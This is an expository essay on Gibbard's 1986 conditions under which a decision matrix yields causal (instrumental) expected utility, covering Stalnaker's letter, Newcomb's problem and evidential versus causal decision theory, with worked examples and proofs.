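# Gibbard's 1986 conditions for a decision matrix to yield instrumental expected utility

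## Decision matrices and two kinds of expected utility

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose among acts when she does not know everything that bears on their results. Its most familiar tool is the decision matrix, a table with a row for each act, a column for each way the world may be, and a description of the result in each cell. One can use the table, together with the agent's probabilities and utilities, to calculate each act's expected utility, and the standard advice is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. But philosophers disagree about what expected utility is, and many tables can represent the same choice without all giving the same expected utilities. Allan Gibbard's *A Characterization of Decision Matrices that Yield Instrumental Expected Utility* (1986) gave conditions under which a table yields instrumental expected utility, which measures, roughly,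 how well an act would serve the agent's aims.

### Acts, states and outcomes

As Johanna Thoma remarks, it has been standard to set out decision problems in a table of this form since Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Jeffrey retells Savage's own example in *Savage's Omelet*. Someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and you have offered to finish the omelet. A sixth egg lies beside the bowl, and you must either use it or waste it. You can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it first, or throw it away.

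| | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |

The rows of the table are acts, the columns are states, and the cells are outcomes. The states form a partition, which is a set of propositions of which exactly one is true. An outcome must specify everything the agent cares about, which is why the table includes the washing-up. In Savage's theory, an act is a function from states to outcomes, so its row describes it completely.

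To evaluate a row, take the utility of the outcome in each column, multiply it by the probability of that column's state, and add up the products:

P(S₁) × u(A, S₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × u(A, Sₙ)

Here u(A, S) is the utility of the outcome in the cell where act A meets state S. Call the total the matrix sum of A. Suppose the egg is good with probability 0.9, and the utilities in the table are 10 and 0 for the bowl, 9 and 7 for the saucer, and 7 and 8 for the bin. The matrix sums are then 9.0 for the bowl, 8.8 for the saucer and 7.1 for the bin. If the probability is 0.8 instead, the saucer has the highest matrix sum, at 8.6 compared with 8.0 for the bowl.

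The probabilities in this formula are unconditional, so each column has the same weight in every row. This causes no problem in the egg example, since where you break an egg has no effect on whether it is rotten. But the definitions require only that the states in the columns form a partition, and it is easy to form one in which the act does affect which state obtains.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail. Suppose passing is worth 10, a free evening is worth 1, and p is the probability that she passes. With "I will pass" and "I will not pass" as the columns, studying has a matrix sum of 10p and not studying has 10p + 1, so not studying wins by one unit for every value of p. The arithmetic is correct, but the advice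 is bad because studying makes passing more likely, and the formula uses the same p whether or not she studies.

The same student could have drawn up another table:

| | She would pass either way (0.3) | She would pass only if she studied (0.5) | She would fail either way (0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Do not study | 11 | 1 | 1 |

Now studying has a matrix sum of 8 and not studying has 4. The advice has reversed, although only the columns have changed and the acts, the exam and the student's opinions about it are the same. So the rule "maximize the matrix sum" is incomplete until we specify which propositions may serve as states. The usual requirement, which the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates with the same student, is that the states must be independent of the acts. That rules out the first table, but "independent" can mean more than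 one thing, and much depends on which meaning is used.

### Newcomb's problem

Another way to correct the student's reasoning is to keep the columns "pass" and "not pass" but let the weight of each column vary from row to row. In the row for act A, the state S has weight P(S | A), its probability conditional on A, which is P(S and A) divided by P(A). Passing is more probable given that she studies than given that she does not, and if the difference is large enough, studying has the higher expected utility.

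But conditional probability reflects evidence, and one event can be evidence for another without causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads on the second toss becomes more probable, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. Likewise, an act can be evidence of a good state without helping to bring it about.

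Robert Nozick published the standard example in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who had devised it. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one. She may take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor she knows to be reliable has already forecast her choice. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecast that she would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor forecast that she would take both.

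| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column the lower row is better by $1,000, so taking both boxes does better in every state and therefore dominates taking one. But taking one box is excellent evidence that the million is there, so an agent who weights the columns by conditional probabilities will take one box. Dominance and weighting by conditional probabilities each looked like common sense, yet here they lead to opposite choices. The student also had a dominance argument, and it was a bad one. Anyone who thinks the agent should take both boxes needs to explain why dominance reasoning fails in the student's case but works in this one.

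### Stalnaker's letter

Robert Stalnaker's *Letter to David Lewis* (1980) gives such an account in about a page and a half. He wrote the letter on 21 May 1972, just after coming across Nozick's puzzle, and it was first published eight years later.

It opens with a technical remark about the conditional "if B were the case, A would be the case", written B > A. On the theory that Stalnaker had published in 1968, this conditional is true when A holds in the nearest possible world in which B holds. Stalnaker notes that for any probability distribution P and any possible proposition B, assigning the number P(B > A) to each proposition A gives another probability distribution. On his theory, this is because there is a single nearest B-world, and exactly one member of any partition is true in it. Exactly one of the corresponding conditionals is therefore true, so their probabilities add up to one.

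What the new distribution is good for, he suggests, is deliberation. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the alternative possible outcomes of an action, and let A be the proposition that the agent performs it. Then

u(A) = P(A > S₁) × u(S₁) + … + P(A > Sₙ) × u(Sₙ)

Stalnaker uses P(A > S) rather than P(S | A) because deliberation compares what will happen if the agent does one thing with what would happen if she did something else instead. When P(S | A) is higher than P(S), the agent takes A to be evidence for S, but she may still be certain that A contributes nothing to S. In that case, he writes, "only an ostrich" would treat the higher number as a reason to do A. Such an agent would be acting to change her evidence while knowing that the facts behind it would stay the same.

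If there is no backwards causation, the formula gives the dominating act the higher expected utility in Newcomb's problem, which agrees with Stalnaker's intuition. He could therefore apply the principle of maximizing expected utility in every case, instead of suspending it where it conflicts with dominance. He also saw that conditional probabilities still determine how the agent should bet once she has chosen. After taking both boxes, she should bet that she will not get the million, since her choice is now part of her evidence. Had she taken one box, she should have bet that she would get it. But this is no reason to regret her choice, because a different one would have changed only the fair betting odds, not the contents of the box.

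The letter's last example is less exotic and more instructive for practical purposes. A correlation between act and outcome may be partly causal and partly not, and the two parts may reinforce each other or even cancel out. Or the agent may not know which kind of correlation it is. Stalnaker imagines a man deciding whether to smoke who gives equal credence to two explanations of the link between smoking and cancer. On the first, a genetic disposition to cancer goes together with a genetic tendency to a nervous temperament, which inclines people to smoke. On the second, smoking causes cancer in some cases. The man has no other way to find out whether he has the temperament, so his smoking would be evidence that he has it.

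Stalnaker gives no figures, so suppose that 20 per cent of smokers and 2 per cent of non-smokers get cancer, that both explanations fit these rates, and that on either explanation the man thinks himself as likely to smoke as not. His conditional probabilities for cancer are then 0.20 if he smokes and 0.02 if he does not, a gap of 18 points. The probabilities of the conditionals depend on which explanation is right. If smoking is a cause, the probability that he would get cancer is 0.20 were he to smoke and 0.02 were he to abstain. If the gene is the cause, smoking makes no difference, and the probability is 0.11 either way, midway between the two rates. If he thinks the two explanations equally likely, averaging over them gives 0.155 for smoking and 0.065 for abstaining, a gap of 9 points. He still has a reason to abstain, but it is half as strong as it would be if he went by the conditional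 probabilities.

### U and V

Stalnaker's proposal reached a wider public through Gibbard and Harper (1976), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a discussion paper that became a much-reprinted book chapter in 1978. They wrote the conditional as A □→ O, "if A were done, O would result", and called it a counterfactual. And they gave the two rival calculations separate names:

V(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(O | A) × u(O)

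U(A) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(A □→ O) × u(O)

The utilities of the outcomes are the same in both lines, so any disagreement between V and U comes from the probabilities. V(A), the evidential expected utility of A, measures the act's value as news, or how glad the agent should be to learn that she is going to do A. U(A) measures the act's efficacy in getting her what she wants. Gibbard and Harper argued that U is the genuine expected utility, and the view that agents should maximize it became the first published form of causal decision theory. Its rival, evidential decision theory, goes back to Richard Jeffrey's 1965 work, in which, as Brad Armendt puts it, the rational choice is the act with the greatest V.

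The two kinds of expected utility agree for most everyday choices. Studying, for example, is evidence that a student will pass an exam because it helps the student pass. The two differ when an act is evidence of something it does not influence, as in Newcomb's problem.

Unlike V, U assumes that there is a fact about which outcome each act would have, including acts the agent never performs. The probabilities P(A □→ O) must add up to one, and they do so only if there is such a fact. J. Dimitri Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, points out that Stalnaker's theory and Gibbard and Harper's both make this assumption. It is open to doubt because, if nobody tosses a coin, it may be false both that it would have landed heads and that it would have landed tails. Partly for this reason, Brian Skyrms and David Lewis built causal theories that don't use probabilities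 of counterfactuals.

### The 1986 chapter

Gibbard returned to the subject in the 1980s. He presented early versions of the paper at the universities of Pittsburgh and Michigan, then took it to Venice in June 1984 for the second international conference on the foundations of utility and risk theory. The full version of the Venice paper was titled "Decision Matrices and Instrumental Expected Utility". The ten-page printed chapter appeared in 1986 in the conference volume, *Recent Developments in the Foundations of Utility and Risk Theory*, edited by Daboni, Montesano and Lines.

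What he and Harper had called U-utility now became instrumental expected utility. The new name suits the quantity, since U values an act as an instrument, for what it would bring about. The stated aim of the chapter is to give conditions under which decision matrices yield this kind of expected utility. In the notation used so far, Gibbard was asking when the following holds for every act A in the table:

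the sum, over all states S, of P(S) × u(A, S) = the sum, over all outcomes O, of P(A □→ O) × u(O)

The left side is Savage's matrix sum, which runs over states and contains no conditionals, while the right side is U, which runs over outcomes without reference to states. Stalnaker's formula may look like Savage's with new weights, but the propositions S₁, …, Sₙ in the letter are possible outcomes, and the formula uses no decision matrix. Nothing guarantees in advance that the two sides will be equal.

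The matrix sum sometimes equals U. The probability that you would get a six-egg omelet if you broke the egg into the bowl is the probability that the egg is good, so U for that act is 9.0, the same as its matrix sum. For the student, the probability that she would pass if she studied is 0.3 + 0.5, or 0.8, and the probability that she would pass if she did not is 0.3, so U is 8 for studying and 4 for not studying. Her three-column table gives the same values. Her two-column table cannot yield U, because it puts studying one unit below not studying whatever probability she gives to passing.

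## The conditions on a matrix and why they suffice

The student's two-column table fails because studying would affect which column she is in. A table can also fail because its columns are too coarse to determine what an act leads to. If a table has neither fault, its matrix sums equal U. Gibbard mentions conditions in the abstract of his 1986 chapter but does not list them, so the conditions and proofs below are reconstructed from the definitions, and his own formulation may differ.

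### The two conditions

The *outcome condition* is that, for every act A and state S, A and S together entail the outcome in their cell. Since an outcome specifies everything the agent cares about, the states must be quite detailed. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* has the same requirement, and Savage built something like it into his definition of a state, which *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* quotes: "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed."

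*Counterfactual independence* requires that S entails A □→ S for every act A and state S. That is, the state that obtains would still obtain whatever the agent did.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, makes a similar pair of assumptions in causal terms, namely that the acts do not causally influence the states and that the states and acts together determine the value of the payoffs. He acknowledges that picking out such states takes causal judgment. But he defines an act's expected utility as the matrix sum, whereas the question here is whether the matrix sum equals an independently defined quantity.

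The table with "I will pass" and "I will not pass" as its columns satisfies the outcome condition, because once we know whether the student studies and whether she passes, we know everything she cares about. But it violates counterfactual independence, because she may study and pass when she would have failed if she had not studied.

For the opposite fault, suppose the examiner has already written the paper, and the student uses "the exam is easy" and "the exam is hard" as her columns. Nothing she does tonight will change the paper, so counterfactual independence holds. But studying for a hard exam may or may not be enough to pass it, so the outcome condition fails. Suppose her probabilities are as follows, with the same totals as before for the three kinds of student she might be:

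| | She would pass either way | She would pass only if she studied | She would fail either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy exam (0.4) | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Hard exam (0.6) | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

If she writes the likelier result in each cell of her easy/hard table, she will put "fail" only where she skips studying and the exam is hard. The matrix sums are then 10 for studying and 5 for not studying. These happen to rank the two options correctly, but both are higher than the correct U values, which are 8 and 4.

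She could instead fill each cell with an average utility, weighting each outcome by the probability, given the state, that the act would lead to it. The studying row then has 10 and about 6.67, the other row has 7.25 and about 1.83, and the matrix sums are 8 and 4. This works for any partition, because P(S) × P(A □→ O | S), added up over the states, is P(A □→ O). But the cells no longer contain outcomes, and she needs the probabilities of the counterfactuals to fill them in, so she might as well calculate U directly.

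Defining the outcome in each cell as the conjunction of the act and the state does not help either. That makes the outcome condition true by definition, but "she studies and the exam is hard" leaves out whether she passes, so it is not an outcome in the required sense. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* treats outcomes as such conjunctions, but it separately assumes that each outcome settles everything the agent cares about.

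### The proof

Take any act A and any state S, and let O be the outcome in their cell. Suppose that S is true.

1. A □→ S, by counterfactual independence.
2. A □→ A, trivially.
3. A □→ (A and S), from 1 and 2.
4. A and S together entail O, by the outcome condition.
5. A □→ O, from 3 and 4.

S was the only assumption about the world in the argument, so S entails A □→ O, whether or not the agent actually does A.

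The rest is bookkeeping. The same outcome can appear in several cells of a row, as "pass, no free evening" does in the first two columns of the student's three-column table. In every state with O in row A, the counterfactual A □→ O is true. In any other state the row has a different outcome, O′, so A □→ O′ is true. A □→ O is then false, because an act that is possible could not lead to two incompatible outcomes at once. Exactly one state obtains, so A □→ O is true if and only if that state is one of those with O in row A. The states exclude one another, so we can add their probabilities:

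P(A □→ O) = the sum of P(S) over all states S with O in row A

Multiplying both sides by u(O) and summing over the outcomes gives U(A) on the left. On the right, each state appears exactly once, in the term for the outcome in its cell, so the total is the matrix sum of A.

In the student's row for not studying, for instance, the last two columns combine into the single outcome "fail with a free evening", with a total probability of 0.7. If she counts studying as a loss of 1 instead of the free evening as a gain of 1, every cell drops by 1. The values for studying and not studying become 7 and 3 instead of 8 and 4, and her choice stays the same.

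### What the proof assumes about counterfactuals

The proof uses four principles about counterfactuals:

- If A were done, A would be done.
- If S would be true and T would be true if A were done, then "S and T" would be true if A were done.
- Whatever follows logically from something that would be true if A were done would also be true if A were done.
- If A is possible, no two incompatible propositions would both be true if A were done.

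The last of these follows from the second and the principle, used in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, that a possible act would not lead to something impossible. All four hold on both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories of counterfactuals, so the proof does not require choosing between them.

Gibbard and Harper's own logic was different. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, reports that they took two axioms to characterize the counterfactual, modus ponens and conditional excluded middle. Modus ponens says that if A and A □→ S are true, so is S. Conditional excluded middle says that either A □→ S or A □→ not-S is true. From these they derived what they called Consequence 1, that if the agent does A, S is true if and only if A □→ S is true. Fusco thinks it plausible that they wanted conditional excluded middle to make the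 probabilities in U add up properly.

The proof above uses neither axiom as a premise, but any table that satisfies the two conditions requires something close to conditional excluded middle. In every possible world some state obtains, and each state entails a counterfactual of the form A □→ O for every act, so there is always a fact about which outcome each act would have. Someone who doubts that there is such a fact for an untossed coin should also doubt that any table for a bet on it satisfies both conditions.

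Gibbard and Harper's axioms help connect counterfactual independence with their notion of causal independence. According to Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, they called a state S causally independent of the choice between acts A and B when A □→ S is true if and only if B □→ S is true. This definition compares two acts, whereas counterfactual independence compares what is true with what would be true if the agent acted differently.

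The two notions nevertheless coincide for a whole partition, provided that the agent must do one of the acts in the table. Suppose that in every possible world, every state is causally independent, in their sense, of the choice between any two acts. Let S be true, and let A be the act the agent does. A □→ S is then true by Consequence 1, and by causal independence B □→ S is true for every other act B, which is what counterfactual independence requires. Conversely, if the state that obtains would obtain whatever the agent did, then each act would lead to that state and to no other. So for any state, the counterfactuals linking it to the various acts are all true or all false.

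### Stating the outcome condition as a counterfactual

The second half of the proof relies only on the result of the first half, that each state S entails A □→ O, where O is the outcome in the cell for A and S. One could therefore drop counterfactual independence and assume this result from the start, as a "counterfactual outcome condition". Given modus ponens for □→, this condition implies the original outcome condition, because if S is true and the agent does A, then A □→ O is true, and hence O is true.

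But it does not imply counterfactual independence. Suppose the student always turns on her desk lamp to study, and she splits the column "she would pass only if she studied" into two, according to whether the lamp will be on tonight. The column in which it will be off does not satisfy counterfactual independence, because if she studied, the lamp would be on. The table still yields U, because she does not care about the lamp, and in both new columns she would pass if she studied and fail if she did not. Together, the two columns therefore contribute the same amount to each row as the old column did.

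The original outcome condition is not enough without counterfactual independence, as the pass/fail table shows. "She studies" and "she will pass" together entail that she passes without a free evening. But "she will pass" does not entail that she would pass if she studied, since she might pass on a lucky guess that she would have changed after studying. More importantly for this student, it does not entail that she would pass if she did not study. The original condition covers only worlds in which the agent does the act. U also depends on what the act would lead to in worlds where she does something else, and counterfactual independence covers those worlds.

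The counterfactual version has a further advantage for tables like the student's three-column one, whose states are themselves about what would happen. "She would pass only if she studied" means that she would pass if she studied and would fail if she did not, so the counterfactual outcome condition holds by definition. Counterfactual independence is harder to establish, because it requires that, if she studied, it would still be true that she would have failed without studying. This does not follow on Stalnaker's theory. Suppose she will not in fact study and will fail. From the nearest world where she studies, the nearest world without studying may be one where she guesses well and passes, rather than the actual world. One can rule this out as far-fetched, but that takes an extra assumption, which the proof of U's value does not need.

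States of this kind are also easy to construct. Each one assigns a result to every act, which reverses Savage's scheme, where each act assigns a result to every state. *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* shows that a decision with c possible consequences and a acts needs at most c to the power a states. The student has two acts and, if we count only passing and failing, two consequences, which makes four states. Her table leaves out the fourth, "she would pass only if she did not study", to which she gives probability zero. The same work sets out four states for a decision whether to continue or quit smoking.

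### The weakest condition

So far the conditions have concerned what states entail, but the sums themselves involve only probabilities and utilities. For a given act A and given probabilities, the matrix sum equals U(A) for every assignment of utilities to outcomes if and only if, for each outcome O,

P(A □→ O) = the sum of P(S) over all states S with O in row A

If no state has O in row A, the sum on the right is zero.

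To prove this, write Q(O) for the sum on the right. Grouping the columns by outcome turns the matrix sum into the sum of Q(O) × u(O) over all outcomes. The difference between the matrix sum and U(A) is therefore the sum, over all outcomes, of

[Q(O) − P(A □→ O)] × u(O)

If every bracket is zero, the difference is zero whatever the utilities are. Conversely, suppose the difference is zero for every assignment of utilities. If one outcome has utility 1 and all the others have utility 0, only that outcome's bracket is left, so it must be zero. The same argument applies to each outcome, so every bracket is zero.

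The requirement covers *every* assignment of utilities because a matrix with wrong probabilities can still give the right answer for some assignments. Errors in the probabilities of two outcomes may cancel out, and an agent who is indifferent between all outcomes will get the right answer from any matrix.

The pass/fail table fails this condition because its "pass" column has the same probability p in both rows, but p would have to be 0.8 for studying and 0.3 for not studying. If her probability of studying is q, whichever of the three kinds of student she is, then p is 0.3 + 0.5q. If she is certain that she will study, p is 0.8, and the matrix sums are 8 for studying, which is correct, and 9 for not studying, which is 5 too high. If she is certain that she won't, p is 0.3, and the sums are 3 for studying, which is 5 too low, and 4 for not studying, which is correct. For any q in between,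 both sums are wrong, and the sizes of the two errors add up to 5, so reducing one increases the other.

A table can also meet the weakest condition without describing the decision correctly. Suppose a spinner, unrelated to the exam, lands on red with probability 0.3, blue with 0.5 and green with 0.2, and the three colors replace the headings of the student's columns without changing the cells. The matrix sums are still 8 and 4, and they would equal U for any other utilities too. But the cells are now false, because the spinner's landing on red does not mean that the student would pass. The table gives the right expected utilities only because the probabilities match. Learning that she had a gift for the subject would change the probabilities of the counterfactuals but not those of the colors.

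The counterfactual outcome condition excludes the spinner, and it is also the weakest condition guaranteeing that the matrix sum equals U(A) for all probabilities and utilities. We already know it is sufficient. To see that it is necessary, suppose it fails. Then in some possible world, S is true but A □→ O is false, where O is the outcome in the cell. An agent who gave that world probability 1 would give S probability 1 and A □→ O probability 0, so the matrix sum would differ from U(A) for some assignment of utilities. This equivalence would fit the title of Gibbard's chapter, since a "characterization" in mathematics normally gives necessary and sufficient conditions, but it too is a reconstruction.

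Few tables meet such a strict standard in practice. Even if the sixth egg is good, you might drop the bowl, so "the egg is good" does not strictly entail that breaking it into the bowl would give you a six-egg omelet. But improbable exceptions make little difference. Suppose each act has an outcome it would lead to, and let e be the probability that this outcome differs from the one in the relevant cell. The matrix sum can then differ from U by at most e times the gap between the best and worst utilities, because the two calculations differ only in those exceptional cases. In the egg example, the utilities run from 0 to 10. If e is 0.005 for each act, and no accident is worse than the ruined omelet, each matrix sum is within 0.05 of U. Breaking the egg into the bowl was ahead of using the saucer by 0.2, so it remains the better of the two.

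## Independence in probability and independence of what one does

The rule that states must be independent of the acts can also be understood as requiring *probabilistic independence*, which holds when P(S | A) = P(S) for every act A and state S. Learning which act she will do would then not change the agent's probabilities for the states. A table can have probabilistic independence without counterfactual independence, and vice versa.

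*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* also lists logical independence, which requires only that every combination of act and state be possible. The student's pass/fail table meets this requirement, so logical independence is not enough. On the textbook's account, evidential and causal decision theory differ in which of the other two kinds they require, although both can write expected utility as the same matrix sum. Savage also wanted states that are independent of the acts, but Fusco (2022) notes in *Counterfactuals and the Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma* that it is controversial which kind of independence Savage meant.

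### When U and V agree

Given the outcome condition, probabilistic independence makes the matrix sum equal V. If the agent does A, the outcome O results exactly when the state is one of those with O in row A. So P(O | A) is the sum of P(S | A) over those states, and probabilistic independence turns each P(S | A) into P(S). Multiplying by u(O) and adding up over the outcomes gives V(A) on one side and the matrix sum on the other. (A must have a probability above zero, or P(S | A) is undefined.)

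Counterfactual independence makes the matrix sum equal U. If a table meets the outcome condition and has both kinds of independence, its matrix sum equals both U and V. But a table can yield U even when V is very different, because counterfactual independence doesn't limit what the acts are evidence for.

Together, the two kinds of independence are sufficient for U and V to agree, but not necessary. The student's pass/fail table has neither kind. But if she is equally likely to study whichever of the three kinds of student she is, her probability of passing is 0.8 given that she studies and 0.3 given that she does not. V is then 8 for studying and 4 for not studying, the same as U. Neither U nor V depends on which table she draws, so the choice of table cannot affect whether they agree.

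The exact condition concerns the counterfactuals themselves. For a given act A, U(A) and V(A) agree under every assignment of utilities if and only if, for each outcome O,

P(A □→ O | A) = P(A □→ O)

In other words, doing A must not be evidence about what A would lead to. Gibbard and Harper's paper contains a result that Fusco calls the collapse lemma, P(A □→ O | A) = P(O | A). It holds because, by Consequence 1, O and A □→ O have the same truth value in every world where the agent does A. The condition therefore amounts to P(O | A) = P(A □→ O) for every outcome O. By the same argument as for the weakest condition on a matrix, V and U agree for every assignment of utilities only if this condition holds.

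Gibbard and Harper illustrate the difference between the two kinds of independence with a story about King Solomon, which Fusco retells. Solomon is wondering whether to send for Bathsheba. He believes that unjust acts like this one are a sign of poor charisma, and that kings without charisma tend to face revolts, but that the act itself would do nothing to bring a revolt about. A revolt is therefore more probable given that he sends for her, but the probability that there would be a revolt if he sent for her is just the unconditional probability of a revolt. That probability would rise if he learned that he was going to send for her, so the exact condition for agreement fails.

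Fusco finds a general criterion in this discussion. An agent believes that an act has no causal power over S when S has the same probability as the counterfactual that S would hold if she did the act, and as the counterfactual that S would hold if she did not. This is weaker than counterfactual independence because it requires only equal probabilities, not entailment. It is still enough for the matrix sum to equal U if the outcome condition holds and exactly one state would obtain under each act. The requirements for the two quantities then look very similar: P(S | A) = P(S) for V, and P(A □→ S) = P(S) for U.

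### Newcomb's problem in two tables

Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time whichever act the agent chooses, and let utility equal dollars. Let the columns be the two possible forecasts, and let p be the probability that the predictor forecast one box. The matrix sums are then 1,000,000p for taking one box and 1,000,000p + 1,000 for taking both, so taking both is ahead by 1,000 for every value of p.

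This prediction table has counterfactual independence, because the predictor has already made the forecast and it would have been the same whatever the agent did. Its matrix sums are therefore the U values. It lacks probabilistic independence, because a one-box forecast has probability 0.9 given that she takes one box and 0.1 given that she takes both. The unconditional probability of a one-box forecast, p, depends on how likely she thinks she is to take one box. If she thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both, p is 0.5, and the sums are 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both.

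Now let the columns be whether the forecast is correct:

| | Prediction correct (0.9) | Prediction wrong (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act dominates in the accuracy table. Taking one box has a matrix sum of 900,000, and taking both has 900 + 100,100, or 101,000. The table meets the outcome condition, and it has probabilistic independence because the predictor is equally reliable about both acts, so these sums are the V values. Weighting the prediction table's columns by their conditional probabilities gives the same value for taking both boxes, since 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000.

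The accuracy table lacks counterfactual independence. If the agent takes one box and the forecast is correct, it would have been wrong had she taken both. The online discussion *Decision theory and partition dependence* uses the same columns to show how someone who applies the causal formula blindly may end up recommending one box. The mistake is to give a column the same weight in both rows when the act affects whether it holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates U with these columns by using, for each act, the probability that the forecast would be correct if the agent did that act. This probability is p for taking one box and 1 − p for taking both, so the results are again 1,000,000p and 1,000,000p + 1,000.

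The stipulation that the predictor is equally reliable about both acts matters. Suppose he is right about 90 per cent of those who take one box but only 80 per cent of those who take both, and the agent gives each act a probability of one half. The accuracy table then gives 850,000 for taking one box and 151,000 for taking both. In the same order, V is 900,000 and 201,000, and U is 550,000 and 551,000, so the table yields neither V nor U.

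If the predictor's forecasts are no better than coin tosses, both tables give 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, and U and V agree. The accuracy table still lacks counterfactual independence, but it now satisfies the weaker criterion, because the forecast has a 0.5 probability of being correct and would have the same probability under either act. V is higher for one box once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent, so the evidential case for one box does not require a highly accurate predictor.

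Dorst disputes that the forecast would have been the same whatever the agent did. He argues that a reliable predictor must be right in nearly all nearby possible worlds as well as in the actual one. If the predictor is right in all of them, then in the nearest world where the agent takes both boxes, he forecast that she would. On Dorst's scale, where a million is worth 100 and a thousand is worth 10, U is then 100 for taking one box and 10 for taking both. This reverses the roles of the two tables, because "the prediction is correct" would now be true whatever she did, while the forecast would vary with her act.

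The proofs are compatible with this reading of the counterfactuals. Dorst admits that his case for it rests mostly on intuition, and he assumes that in the nearest world the predictor still succeeds and the contents of the box are different. A causal theorist will say that the relevant world has the same history as ours up to the moment of choice, including the same money in the box. Dorst agrees that the choice does not cause the money to be there. He concludes that counterfactuals are a poor guide to causation, which is a problem for U as a formulation of causal decision theory but not an argument for V.

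### Skyrms's identity

V and U are more closely related than the Newcomb figures suggest. Let U(A | B) be the matrix sum that A would have if the agent first learned B and updated her probabilities for the states, with the states outside her influence as before. Skyrms points out that

V(A) = U(A | A)

The evidential value V(A) of an act A is its Savage expected utility conditional on A. Conditioning on A changes the weight of each state S from P(S) to P(S | A), and the matrix sum with those weights is V(A).

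In Newcomb's problem, there are four such conditional values:

| | Given that she takes one box | Given that she takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Value of taking one box | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of taking both boxes | 901,000 | 101,000 |

The V values are at the top left and the bottom right, so comparing them means evaluating each act by a different set of beliefs about what is in the box. Within either column the beliefs stay the same, and taking both boxes is better by 1,000. The columns differ only in what Stalnaker called the fair betting odds.

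Gibbard and Harper had also observed that an act's V equals its U once the agent knows that she will do it. As Fusco reports, they added that this does not make the two theories give the same advice, because the equality need not hold for the alternatives. When the agent knows that she will take one box, U for that act is 900,000, equal to its V. But U for taking both is then 901,000, whereas its V was 101,000.

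Skyrms uses the identity to define a *ratifiable* act as one for which, given that the agent does it, no alternative has a higher conditional value. In Newcomb's problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable. Richard Jeffrey had introduced ratifiability, without defining it precisely, to deal with such cases inside his evidential theory.

### Which table should guide the choice?

Both sides can accept everything proved so far, because the conditions determine which quantity a matrix computes, not whether an agent should maximize it. An evidentialist can grant that the prediction table yields U and object to the table for that reason.

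The evidentialist argues for the accuracy table as follows. The agent is 90 per cent confident that the forecast is correct, whichever act she chooses. Nearly everyone who takes one box leaves with a million, and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. Since the agent wants only money, she should take one box. The prediction table gives a forecast of one box the same weight in both rows, although the agent thinks that forecast is nine times as likely if she takes one box as if she takes both. The evidentialist thinks the student made the same mistake with her pass/fail table. The evidentialist can add, following *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, that probabilistic independence has a simple definition, while the notion of causal influence remains disputed.

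The causal theorist answers that the accuracy table is the one that repeats the student's mistake, because the agent's act helps determine which column she is in. In the "correct" column, the opaque box contains a million in the upper cell and nothing in the lower one, and no choice she makes now can move her between those cells. If she takes one box and finds the million, taking both would have put her in the "wrong" column, with $1,001,000. Whether yesterday's forecast was correct depends partly on what she does today. Dorst illustrates this with the sentence "A year ago, I was one year away from going to the zoo." It is grammatically about the past, but its truth depends on whether the speaker goes to the zoo today.

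The winnings of past players do not settle the matter either. The textbook compares them to the wealth of people who fly business class, which is no reason to think that buying the ticket would make you rich. Players who took one box and won $1,000,000 would have won $1,001,000 by taking both, and players who took both and won $1,000 would have won nothing by taking one. A friend who could see into the box and wanted the agent to have as much money as possible would advise her to take both, whatever he saw.

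The textbook also describes a case in which the predictor threatens to reveal the contents unless the agent pays him 100,000. Even an evidentialist would take both boxes if she saw the contents, since her act would no longer be evidence about them. If the predictor is 90 per cent reliable about this too, V for refusing to pay is 101,000, and V for paying and then taking one box is 800,000. So she should pay 100,000 to avoid learning the fact that would show her which act wins more. This result is uncomfortable for the evidentialist, but it is not a contradiction, because refusing to pay really would be bad news about the box.

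Causal theorists also face awkward cases. In an example Skyrms calls the Nice Demon, a predictor whom the agent regards as infallible has arranged to reward her if she does what he forecast. The reward is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, and she is 90 per cent confident that he forecast the first. V is 1 for the first act and 2 for the second, while U is 0.9 and 0.2. Causal decision theory therefore recommends the first act, even though she is certain that if she does the second she will get twice as much. Its defender must say that the demon has probably already arranged to reward the first act, in which case the second would bring her nothing.

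The evidential argument for taking one box in Newcomb's problem looks strongest when the predictor is infallible, because the "wrong" column then has probability zero and the choice seems to be between $1,000,000 and $1,000. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this oversimplifies, because an agent who takes one box and gets the million would still have done better by taking both. She can be certain that the prediction is correct and still believe that it would have been wrong if she had chosen differently.

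## How causal decision theory chooses its states

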